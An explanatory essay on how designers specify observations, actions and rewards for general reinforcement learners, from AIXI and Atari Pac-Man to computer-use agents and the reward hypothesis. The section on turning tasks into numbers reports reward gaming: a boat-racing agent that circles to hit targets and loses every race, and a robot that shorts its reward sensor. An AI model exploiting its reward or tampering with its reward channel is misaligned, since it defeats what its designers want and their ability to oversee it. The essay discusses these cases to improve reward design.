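# Specifying Rewards for General Learning Agents

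## The learner, its environment and the reward signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. The designer is the person or team that decides what the program observes, what it can do and what earns reward. A general learner is an agent built to learn many environments without being told in advance how any of them works. Because it starts out ignorant, the reward is nearly its only source of information about what the designer wants, so what it learns to do depends heavily on when the reward is high and when it is low.

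In the 1980 arcade game Pac-Man, a player steers a yellow disc around a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Someone who has never seen the game and doesn't know the rules sees a screen, can push a stick in four directions, and gets a number after every push, usually 0, often 10, and now and then 50. A human would work out the game fairly quickly by drawing on ideas about walls, food and being chased. A general learner has none of these ideas. It receives the screen as a grid of colour values and its moves as four arbitrary labels, and the number is its only indication of what is good or bad.

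Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this set-up to seven Atari games. Their network received the video image, the change in score as its reward, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. They gave it no information about any particular game, but it still beat all earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human on three.

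### One turn of the loop

Learner and environment take turns. At each step the learner outputs an action, one of the choices the designer allows it. The environment, which is everything outside the learner, returns an observation (the data the learner receives at that step) and a reward. Suppose the action is "left". The game program moves Pac-Man one square left, moves the ghosts, removes the dot on that square, adds 10 to the score and draws a new screen. The screen goes back to the learner as the observation and the 10 as the reward. The learner stores all of this and the next step begins. The growing record is the history,

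$$h_t = a_1 o_1 r_1\, a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots a_t o_t r_t,$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. A policy is the learner's rule for getting from the history to the next action, or to a probability for each action.

An episode is one run of a task from its start to a reset, such as a game of Pac-Man from the first dot to the last life. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, and it is the return that the designer builds the learner to maximise, even where that means passing up a reward now. Often later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward's weight for each step of delay:

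$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose Pac-Man can have either a dot worth 10 right now or a power pill worth 50 five steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the pill is worth $50 \times 0.9^5 \approx 29.5$ now, so the learner should go for the pill. If the game and its scoring stay the same but $\gamma = 0.5$, the pill is worth only about 1.6 and the learner should eat the dot.

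The discount factor is part of the specification and sets how far ahead the learner has reason to look. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which all the remaining rewards together carry less than a chosen share of the total weight. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a share of one percent, the horizon is 459 steps, or about half a minute of play at fifteen decisions a second.

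Leaving out the discount can also cause problems. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape has a return of exactly 1, so a robot that wanders for an hour before finding the exit earns the same return as one that walks straight out. Either a discount factor below 1 or a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would fix this.

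An environment is fully observable if the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, and partially observable otherwise. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory describe the state of a game completely, while the player sees only the screen. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and one frame of Ms. Pac-Man can miss a ghost because the ghosts flicker. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by giving their network the last four frames at once. Hausknecht and Stone found that none of the 49 games they considered was still partially observable with four frames, so they created one that was by blanking out the Pong screen at random half of the time. Outside games, a few recent observations are rarely enough, and the fully general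 solution is to let the policy depend on the entire history.

### Acting in an unknown environment

Mathematically, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. In an unknown environment, the learner does not know which rule applies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as dynamics plus a reward function, and the learner is uncertain about both. In Pac-Man, for example, it has to discover that ghosts move and that touching one is bad.

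One principled way to cope is Bayesian. The learner keeps a list of candidate environments, each with a weight for how plausible it is. After each step it multiplies every weight by the probability which that candidate gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For a candidate $\nu$ with starting weight $w(\nu)$,

$$w(\nu \mid h_t) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\,\nu(o_1 r_1 \dots o_t r_t \mid a_1 \dots a_t).$$

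Suppose there are two candidate environments. In A, the learner always loses a life when it touches a ghost. In B, it loses a life unless it has just eaten a power pill, in which case it receives a reward of 200. A is the simpler rule and starts with eight times the weight of B. The learner then touches a ghost right after eating a pill and receives 200. If that event had a probability of 1 percent under A (allowing for some noise) and 90 percent under B, the weights are now in the ratio 0.08 to 0.9, and B has about 92 percent of the total.

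To choose an action, the learner works out the expected return of each option under every candidate, averages the results by weight, and picks the option with the highest average. The weighted average of the candidates is called the mixture. The learner needs no separate bonus for exploring. If touching a ghost after a pill might give a reward of 200 every time for the rest of the game, then trying it once has a high expected return because of what the learner would find out. Genewein and colleagues note that the learner stops exploring on its own once more information would no longer increase its expected return.

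### AIXI

AIXI is what results from taking this scheme to its limit. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as a reinforcement learning agent for an arbitrary unknown environment, assuming unlimited computing power. Its list of candidates contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action at step $t$ as

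$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \dots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \dots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, and $q$ is a program for it. Given a list of actions, the program outputs a list of observations and rewards, so each program is one guess at how the world works. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything that has happened so far, followed by one particular imagined future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.

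The square bracket is the total reward in that future, up to $m$ steps ahead. The fixed look-ahead $m$ takes the place of a discount factor. To the left, maximums alternate with sums. The learner takes a maximum where it chooses an action, because it will choose the best one available, and a sum where the environment responds, because it can only average over the possible responses. The $\arg\max$ at the front selects the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, observes what happens and repeats the whole calculation.

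The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favors short programs. AIXI needs some preference of this kind because infinitely many programs fit any history. For example, the first 10,000 steps of a Pac-Man game fit both a program for ordinary Pac-Man and one in which the dots become poisonous after step 10,000. The second program needs extra bits to specify the change, and each extra bit halves its weight, so twenty extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. AIXI still considers every program that fits the history, but it relies mostly on the short ones.

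The mixture predicts very well. Veness and colleagues give Hutter's result that the expected sum of its squared prediction errors, over all time, is at most $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. For an environment of 10,000 bits, that limit is about 6,900 however long the learner runs, so the errors must approach zero.

The bound applies only along the sequence of actions the learner actually takes, though, so the learner can remain wrong about actions it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", whose starting weights heavily favour environments where any departure from some fixed habit brings zero reward forever. As long as the habit earns a reasonable amount of reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the penalty isn't real. AIXI is optimal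 in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's own weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning no program can carry out its calculation exactly. Even the planning part alone is infeasible by brute force. With four moves and sixteen possible responses at each step, a ten-step look-ahead has $64^{10}$ branches, or about $10^{18}$. Veness and colleagues replaced both the search and the list of programs with approximations that need less computation, and the resulting agent learned a simplified Pac-Man among other games. AIXI is mainly useful to designers as a clear example of a learner that does exactly what the definitions imply.

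### Learning without a model

AIXI plans. It works out the consequences of its actions inside a model of the environment, starting afresh at each step. The network that Mnih and colleagues trained has no such model. It takes in four frames and puts out, for each move, an estimate $Q$ of the return that will follow. The estimates start as noise, and training corrects them a little at a time, following the rule

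$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the current input, $s'$ the next one and $\alpha$ a small step size. The bracket compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one: the reward that just came in plus the best estimate from the new position. At no point does the network predict the next screen.

AIXI uses predicted rewards to select every action. In trial-and-error training, rewards are used to update the network, but the finished network receives only frames, so it would play the same if the rewards were cut off after training. A network that estimates $Q$ still outputs forecasts of return, but policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward, don't require such forecasts. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a human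 who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Turner argues that the presses strengthen whatever was going on in the network at the time, such as spotting trash and grabbing it, and that this need not involve any notion of the button. Turner counts AIXI as an explicit reward maximiser but doubts that it is the limiting form of any system people train.

I would not lean too hard on the labels, however.

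"Model-free" describes how a network was trained, and a network trained this way can still learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such an agent, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had learned to form plans internally, and when the researchers altered those plans, its behaviour changed to match. Some systems combine the two approaches by design. For example, MuZero plans with a learned model and then trains its policy to predict the moves chosen by planning, as Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues explain in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Full generality does not require a model. Kim and Lee proved that an idealised agent that only predicts its own returns gets arbitrarily close to optimal play in the long run, provided that the true pattern of returns is among its hypotheses.

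### From the task to the number

The intended task is what the designer wants done, and it exists in the designer's head. The reward function is a rule, usually a piece of code, that turns events, states or observations into rewards. The reward is a number that reaches the learner through the reward channel, a physical or software route. In Pac-Man, the intended task might be to clear the maze, the reward function might set the reward equal to each change in score, and the channel might run from a few bytes of console memory through a script to the learner's input.

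The reward rule can fail to match the task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly but lost every race. The rule worked as written, but it rewarded hitting targets, whereas the designers wanted the agent to win races. Pac-Man has a milder mismatch, since eating ghosts after a power pill adds to the score without clearing any of the maze.

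The reward the learner receives can also differ from what the rule specifies. The same paper imagines a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Rewriting the rule would not help, because the fault is in the sensor. A Pac-Man script would have the same problem if it read the wrong byte of memory, or if the learner could write to the byte it reads. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses separate symbols for the reward function the designer intended and the one running on the machine, and a separate term, observed reward, for what the agent receives.

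The learner's history contains only the last of these, the number it received. If both the shower and baking cakes yield high rewards, the robot may suspect that one of the two readings is faulty, but it cannot tell which from the numbers alone. AIXI has the same problem. The $r$ in its formula is the reward it received, and its candidate programs have to reproduce those numbers, regardless of what the designer meant by them.

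The standard theory defines the reward computation as outside the learner's control. Sutton and Barto treat it as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's own body. They reason that this computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Hutter likewise gives the agent and the environment separate work tapes, and neither can access the other's. On an actual computer, the learner, the game and the reward code may all be stored on the same disk, so the designer has to enforce the separation.

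## Choosing what the learner sees and does

Before assigning rewards to events, the designer has to decide what data the learner receives and which actions it can take. Giving the learner more data provides more relevant information but also more irrelevant information, and at the start the learner can't tell them apart. Finer actions allow better play but make good play harder to find. Veness and colleagues tested their approximation of AIXI on a partially observable version of Pac-Man that is small enough to write out completely.

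### Pac-Man in 26 bits

The maze is 17 by 17 squares and has four ghosts. At the start of each episode, every empty square has a 50 percent chance of getting a food pellet. The ghosts move at random until they come within five squares of Pac-Man, counted along rows and columns, and then chase it for a short time. The episode ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or Pac-Man eats all the food.

After each move, the learner receives 16 bits about its surroundings, but never a map. The last column gives the values for a sample step, with each group of four in the order up, right, down, left.

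| Bits | What they report | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Whether there is a wall on each side | 1010 |
| 4 | Whether a ghost is in direct line of sight in each direction | 0001 |
| 3 | Whether Pac-Man can smell food within 2, 3 or 4 squares | 111 |
| 4 | Whether food is in direct line of sight in each direction | 0100 |
| 1 | Whether a power pill is active | 0 |

The four possible moves take 2 bits, and the reward takes 8.

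| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Making a move | −1 |
| Running into a wall | −10 |
| Eating a pellet | +10 |
| Getting caught by a ghost | −50 |
| Collecting all the food | +100 |

If several events happen at once, their rewards add up. In Veness and colleagues' example, hitting a wall and getting caught gives −60, so the penalty for hitting a wall apparently replaces the usual penalty for moving.

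In the sample step, Pac-Man is in a horizontal corridor and moves right, onto a square with a pellet. There are now walls above and below it, a ghost in view to the left, and another pellet two squares to the right. The reward is −1 + 10 = 9. The program sends rewards as unsigned integers, so it first adds a constant that makes all of them non-negative. The lowest possible total is −60 and the highest is 109, for a move that eats the last pellet. That makes 170 values, too many for seven bits but not for eight. With an offset of 60, the 9 becomes 69, which is 01000101 in binary. If the moves are numbered from zero in the same order as above, "right" is 01, and the whole step is

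$$\underbrace{01}_{\text{action}}\;\;\underbrace{1010\;0001\;111\;0100\;0}_{\text{observation}}\;\;\underbrace{01000101}_{\text{reward}}$$

The offset does not affect the learner's choices, because every plan the learner compares has the same number of steps, and so the offset adds the same amount to each. The data does not include the meaning of the observation bits, so the learner has to find out by hitting walls that the first bit has something to do with going up.

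### What the agent learned

The agent predicts each new bit from at most the 96 most recent ones (its context depth), which cover a little under four steps of play. To choose each move, it simulates 500 possible futures, looking four steps ahead. At first it moves almost entirely at random. The chance of a random move is multiplied by 0.99999 after each step, so it falls to about 61 percent after 50,000 steps and 8 percent after 250,000.

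At several points Veness and colleagues switched off the random moves and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (2013), which tested other learners on a replica of the game, reports, from their graphs, an average between −1 and 1 per step after about 50,000 steps, depending on the settings, and between 1 and 1.5 after about 250,000. Since each move loses 1 point and a pellet earns 10, an agent that never gets caught must eat a pellet every four or five moves to reach the later average, and one that does get caught must eat more. Scores rose with experience and with the number of simulated futures.

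Veness and colleagues watched the agent play and concluded that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts that were chasing it. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. This is probably because every square of such a corridor looks the same, and if all the food is more than four steps away, every plan that avoids the walls has the same predicted reward.

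The agent had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the paper's list of rewards includes nothing for eating a ghost. If the list is complete, a chase loses 1 per step and earns nothing directly, so the agent was mostly right to leave the ghosts alone. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* mentions rewards for catching a ghost and for eating a power pill in its description of the replica, which is some evidence that the list is incomplete. Hutter and Visentin's *MC-AIXI-CTW*, a simple version of the agent, includes Pac-Man as an example, but the introduction to the package gives no reward values. If there was a reward for eating ghosts, the short look-ahead may explain the failure, since many chases take more than four steps. The power-pill bit also doesn't show how much time is left, which makes a long chase risky.

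Other designers have made both the ghosts and their value much clearer. InstaDeep's *PacMan Environment* gives +200 for each ghost eaten in the 30 steps after a power-up. A second version of its documentation, *PacMan (Environment)*, lists an observation with the full maze and the positions of the player, ghosts and power-ups.

Later learners did about as well on the 16-bit game with less computation. In *Context Tree Maximizing*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) replaced the planning with simple updates of estimated returns and found equally good policies in about a tenth of the time.

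### From bits to pixels

Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or audio. Even one Atari frame has 160 by 210 pixels with 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits in total, and a context of 96 bits would cover fewer than 14 of those pixels.

Frames of this size are the default observation in the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling, 2012), a common interface to dozens of Atari 2600 games. Every game also has the same 18 actions, which combine the joystick's nine positions with its one button, pressed or not.

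Few games need all 18 actions. The interface can supply the minimal set for each game, but Bellemare and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. In the current version of the software, Farama Foundation's *Pacman* has five actions by default and all 18 as an option. At twelve decisions a second, one second of play has about 240 million possible action sequences with five actions and about $10^{15}$ with 18. But by choosing the five, the designer gives the learner a little knowledge about the game that it would otherwise have to learn.

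The console's memory is another possible observation. Its 128 bytes describe the game completely, but a complete observation can still be a poor one if the learner can't make use of its form. Bellemare and colleagues compared the memory with four ways of summarising the screen and found no overall advantage. In Boxing the learner that read the memory scored 44, compared with 16 for the best screen-based learner, but in Zaxxon it scored 304, compared with 3,365. They suggest that the picture contains structure that is hard to extract from the memory bits. Things close together on the screen are likely to affect each other soon, while neighbouring bits of memory may be unrelated.

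### Skipping, merging and stacking frames

The console produces 60 frames a second, and most Atari learners don't choose a new action for each one. With frame skipping, the learner chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for several frames, usually four or five (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). This makes the learning problem simpler and the program faster. With 18 actions, one second of play has about $10^{75}$ possible action sequences if the learner acts on every frame, but only about $10^{15}$ if it acts on every fifth. Skipping also makes the same discount factor cover more playing time. The 459-step horizon for $\gamma = 0.99$ lasts less than 8 seconds at 60 decisions a second and 38 seconds at twelve. However, the learner can't react to an event until its next decision or time a move more precisely than the skip allows.

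Skipping frames can also make objects disappear. Atari programmers often drew an object only on every other frame, because 1970s television screens faded slowly enough that players didn't notice. A learner that receives every fourth frame might get only even-numbered ones, and would then never see an object drawn on odd-numbered frames. The usual remedy is to merge two successive frames into one picture, by averaging their colours or by pooling them. This brings the object back, but anything that moves quickly may appear in two places at once.

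Neither of these steps shows which way things are moving. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with frame stacking, which gives the learner four pictures at once. With the pictures taken four frames apart, the stack spans a fifth of a second, which is long enough to tell whether a ghost is approaching. The learner has no information about anything earlier except what is still visible on the screen. In Pac-Man, much of this history is visible, since the missing dots show where the player has been.

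A learner can score well without using any of this. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same game, and a program could do well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues therefore added "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence then soon goes wrong, so the learner has to respond to what it sees.

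### Agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard

Many agents from 2025 and 2026 see what a person would see and use the same controls. Most start from large models already trained on images and text, which gives them a big advantage over the Atari learners, which had to learn from scratch that a patch of colour was a ghost. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D games from 1280 by 720 colour video, with no hidden information from the game. The agent outputs text, which a program converts into mouse clicks, mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys. Because the interface is the same in every game, the team could test the agent in games it had not trained on.

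A task can still be harder for humans than for an agent using the same controls. Some of the tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and the human players often ran out of time. The SIMA Team attributes this partly to slow starts and system delays, and partly to the players' difficulty in operating the controls as fluidly as the agent did.

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop software, have a similar design. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) receives screenshots and can press keys, type, move the mouse, click, drag and scroll. It can also wait, request a new screenshot, ask the user for information, or end the task and report success or failure. The main difficulty with screenshots is working out exactly where to click. *SCALECUA* (2026) uses a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions, which gives the agent a million places to click. It rescales the grid to a screen of 1280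 by 800 pixels, so neighbouring positions are 1.28 pixels apart horizontally and 0.8 vertically, which is fine enough for any normal button.

The designer can make this easier by providing the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on the screen, which most software produces for screen readers. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), agents with the tree select an element by its identifier, while agents with only screenshots use the same actions but have to find each location themselves. *ProSoftArena* (2026) includes a third option, a screenshot with labels drawn on the elements that the agent can use. But the tree contains only what the software's developers put there, so a chart, for example, might appear as a single element with no description of its contents.

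How much to show the agent also depends on where it will be used. The agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) mainly reads the game's internal state and acts through high-level commands, using screenshots for things that are hard to infer from the state. This is reasonable because its users are game developers, who can easily provide the state data. An agent meant for arbitrary commercial games can't rely on having that data.

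On a desktop, a click goes to a fixed point on the screen, but in many 3D games moving the mouse turns the camera. *GTAGym* (2026) therefore uses relative mouse movements. It also lets the agent set how long to hold each key. *Apprentice* (2026) left out relative movement and scrolling because none of its nine games needed them. This gives the agent less to learn, but it also means the agent could not play a game that requires either control.

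The designer also has to decide how much the agent should do before it looks again. *GameWorld* (2026) allows exactly one action per response, to keep comparisons between models consistent. *CUA-Gym* (2026) lets the agent put several actions into one response, and during reinforcement learning the agent learned to group actions with predictable results. Clicking on a field and typing a name into it are good actions to group. But if a pop-up appears after the click, the agent types the name into the wrong place and only finds out afterwards.

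In real-time games, even a single action may come too late. An Atari emulator waits for the learner, so Bellemare and colleagues could use search programs that took around 15 seconds to choose each action, which then controlled a twelfth of a second of play. The environment in *LOLPlay* (2026), built on the online battle game League of Legends, keeps running while the agent decides, so an enemy may have moved by the time the agent clicks on it. Under these conditions, a slower model with better judgement can lose to a faster one, and the designer has to decide whether speed is part of the intended task.

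The actions available to an agent determine what it can interfere with. *GameWorld* rejects any action outside the game's own controls, such as a call to the operating system. *cua-speedrun* (2026) runs one of its agents, Codex, in a separate sandbox with its own files and instructs it to operate the task desktop only through the supplied interface. An instruction is weaker protection than making an action unavailable, because it only works if the agent follows it.

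### When the learner cannot see what earns the reward

The Pac-Man learner can't see a ghost around a corner, but it still loses 50 if the ghost catches it. Suppose two corners produce the same 16-bit observation. Going around the first gives a reward of 9, for a move and a pellet, and going around the second gives −51, for a move and being caught by a ghost. If both are equally common, a learner that considers only the current observation will value each at −21 and avoid both, missing the pellet. Memory would help if the ghost had been in view a few steps earlier. The +100 for clearing the maze also depends on something the learner can't observe, because it has no count of the remaining pellets and can't be sure which one is the last.

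How much this matters depends on how often it happens. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* tried a controller with no memory on the replica of this Pac-Man. After about 50,000 steps of experience, it averaged −0.2 per step, which is within the range for the AIXI approximation at that stage. It also earned more per episode than the paper's proposed predictive models, probably because food was plentiful and the bits showed where it was. The researchers then removed the bits that gave the direction of food and left only seven pellets, in fixed places. In this version, one of the predictive models came out ahead. The walls and ghosts were as visible as before, so hiding the main source of reward made memory useful.

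For AIXI and its approximations, the reward is a kind of observation, because it is part of the history they use to make predictions. One of the problems Veness and colleagues tested their agent on is a 4-by-4 grid in which the observation is always the same. The agent earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, which also moves it to another square at random. If it has gone right several times without a reward, it is probably at the right-hand edge and should try going down. The agent learned to play nearly optimally in 25,000 steps from only its own moves and the rewards. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues could not do the same, since the reward is not part of its input.

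Another solution is to let the learner give up some reward for information. In the Tiger problem, also in the tests by Veness and colleagues, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. The expected reward for opening a door is −45 without listening and −6.5 after listening once. If the agent listens twice and gets the same answer, it can be 97 percent sure, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7, minus the 2 lost by listening. The agent came close to the best possible play here too.

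Computer-use agents often face the same choice. Suppose the reward depends on whether a file was saved in the right folder, but the agent sees only that the "save" window has closed. It can open the folder and check if its actions allow this and it has enough steps left. Sometimes the agent cannot check directly. The evaluator in *LOLPlay* uses internal game data that the agent never receives, so the agent can judge how well it is doing only from its screenshots.

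## Setting the size and sign of rewards and penalties

A designer who assigns −50 for capture and +10 for a pellet is deciding how bad capture is relative to how good a pellet is. This assumes that a single number at each step can express what the designer wants.

### Whether one number per step is enough

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the learner receives over time. This is known as the reward hypothesis.

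*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when this holds. It treats a designer's wishes as preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, such as a 90 percent chance of clearing the maze and a 10 percent chance of capture. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

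| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into both gambles, at the same odds, doesn't change which one the designer prefers |
| Continuity | If clearing the maze is better than idling, and idling is better than capture, then some gamble between clearing and capture is exactly as good as idling |
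| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. They guarantee that every history has a utility, a number whose expected value ranks all the gambles correctly. A reward then exists almost trivially: after each step, pay the learner the change in the utility of its history. But calculating that change may require remembering everything that has happened. With the fifth condition, the utility of a step $t$ followed by a future $h$ breaks up into

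$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

so the reward $r(t)$ needs no memory. The result also covers the usual case in which the preferences concern what the designer observes, which may be more than the learner does.

Some simple tasks fail the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a learner on a grid that should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No reward based on its position and move makes those four policies better than all the others.

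An even smaller task of theirs, with two states and two actions, shows why. A learner alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a left or right button in each. The designer wants it to use a different button in each room, so left-right and right-left are good policies, while left-left and right-right are bad. A Markov reward function assigns a reward to each of the four possible presses. The two good policies together use each press once, and so do the two bad ones, so both pairs earn the same total. No such reward function can therefore make both good policies earn more than both bad ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it gives left and right presses in the same room the same weight.

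Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. Its use for designing a general learner's rewards is limited, because it needs a full description of the environment, and a task can have a matching reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

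### What memory can fix

In the two-room task, the correct button in the second room depends on which button the learner pressed in the first. If the state includes the previous press, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new press differs from it. In the grid task, the state only needs to store the first direction, and the designer can reward every move that matches it. Bowling and colleagues accept this reply and point to later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves the example by constructing a richer state.

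The designer can automate the tracking of past events that a reward depends on. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early treatment of the problem, the designer writes conditions on the past in a formal logic of time, and an algorithm adds the memory needed to the state. A more recent tool is the reward machine, a small program that tracks progress through a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses the example of a miner who earns 1 for reaching the market after collecting gold, 1.1 after collecting platinum, and nothing after stepping on a trap or doing things in the wrong order. The machine records what the miner has collected, since the miner's position doesn't show it.

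The learner also needs the information the machine has stored. AIXI can infer it from its whole history, but an Atari network that receives only four frames often can't, so the designer would have to include the machine's state in the observation.

Letting the reward depend on past events also helps to express some attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin flip pays the learner 0 or 1, and the learner then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, averaging 1.5. A designer who strongly dislikes variation may want the learner to choose the opposite of the coin's result, so that the total is always 1. The reward can produce this behaviour only if it depends on the coin's result as well as the current choice.

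### Wishes that don't fit

Suppose a designer thinks that no number of pellets justifies any risk of capture. This violates continuity, since no gamble that includes capture is as good as idling. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call this kind of preference "Safety First" and show that it needs a reward with two parts. The learner compares plans on the first part, safety, and uses the second, pellets, only to break ties. It would therefore give up a whole maze of pellets to reduce the risk of capture by one in a billion. Exact ties are also unlikely when the learner has to estimate the risks, so pellets might hardly ever affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that eases both problems by allowing some slack in each part.

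Limits on how often something may happen cause a different problem. Suppose the designer wants as many pellets as possible, with capture in at most 1 percent of games. The designer then prefers a plan that collects 100 pellets with no risk of capture to one that collects 150 with a 5 percent risk. Now suppose the learner follows whichever plan is chosen in only one game out of ten and plays the rest with no risk. The riskier plan leads to capture in only 0.5 percent of games overall, so it is allowed, and the designer prefers it because it collects more pellets. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

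Some people's values may be incomplete, meaning that they don't rank every pair of outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Using several numbers as the reward helps with some of these limits. For example, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, including the two good ones in the two-room task, some reward with several parts picks out that set.

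*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists eleven ways of stating a goal, most of which can express more than a Markov reward. However, a Markov reward has a big practical advantage because a learner can calculate the value of a long plan from the next reward and the value of what follows, and most standard algorithms rely on this. A Markov reward seems good enough for Pac-Man if the designer is willing to accept some risk of capture in exchange for enough pellets. The designer then has to decide how much risk to accept for a given number of pellets.

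### Pricing the risk of capture

In the 16-bit Pac-Man of Veness and colleagues, moving onto a pellet earns 10 for the pellet minus 1 for the move, or 9 in total. If there is also a probability $p$ that a ghost catches Pac-Man there, which carries a penalty of 50, the expected immediate reward is $9 - 50p$. This is positive if $p$ is below 18 percent.

That break-even point assumes the alternative earns zero, which is impossible in this game. A safe move onto an empty square earns −1, so if that is the alternative, the learner should accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

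*Week 1*, from a course at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), uses a Pac-Man game with the same rewards for moves and pellets but a penalty of 500 for capture and a bonus of 500 for winning. The limit is now 9/500, or 1.8 percent. DTU calls these numbers arbitrary and invites students to think about how other values would change Pac-Man's behaviour.

Both limits are for a single pellet, and the risk accumulates with each one. A learner that takes ten pellets has a 14 percent chance of surviving if each carries an 18 percent risk, and an 83 percent chance if each carries a 1.8 percent risk. A designer may want to start with an acceptable risk and work backwards to the penalty. If the learner should accept at most a 0.1 percent risk of capture per pellet, the penalty has to be about 9,000.

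In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox applies the same test to self-driving cars. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a drive with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is more than staying parked earns, even though almost nobody would accept those odds. The rewards favour driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Knox converts such figures into kilometres per collision, which designers can judge much more easily than a reward of −50 because they can compare them with the records of human drivers.

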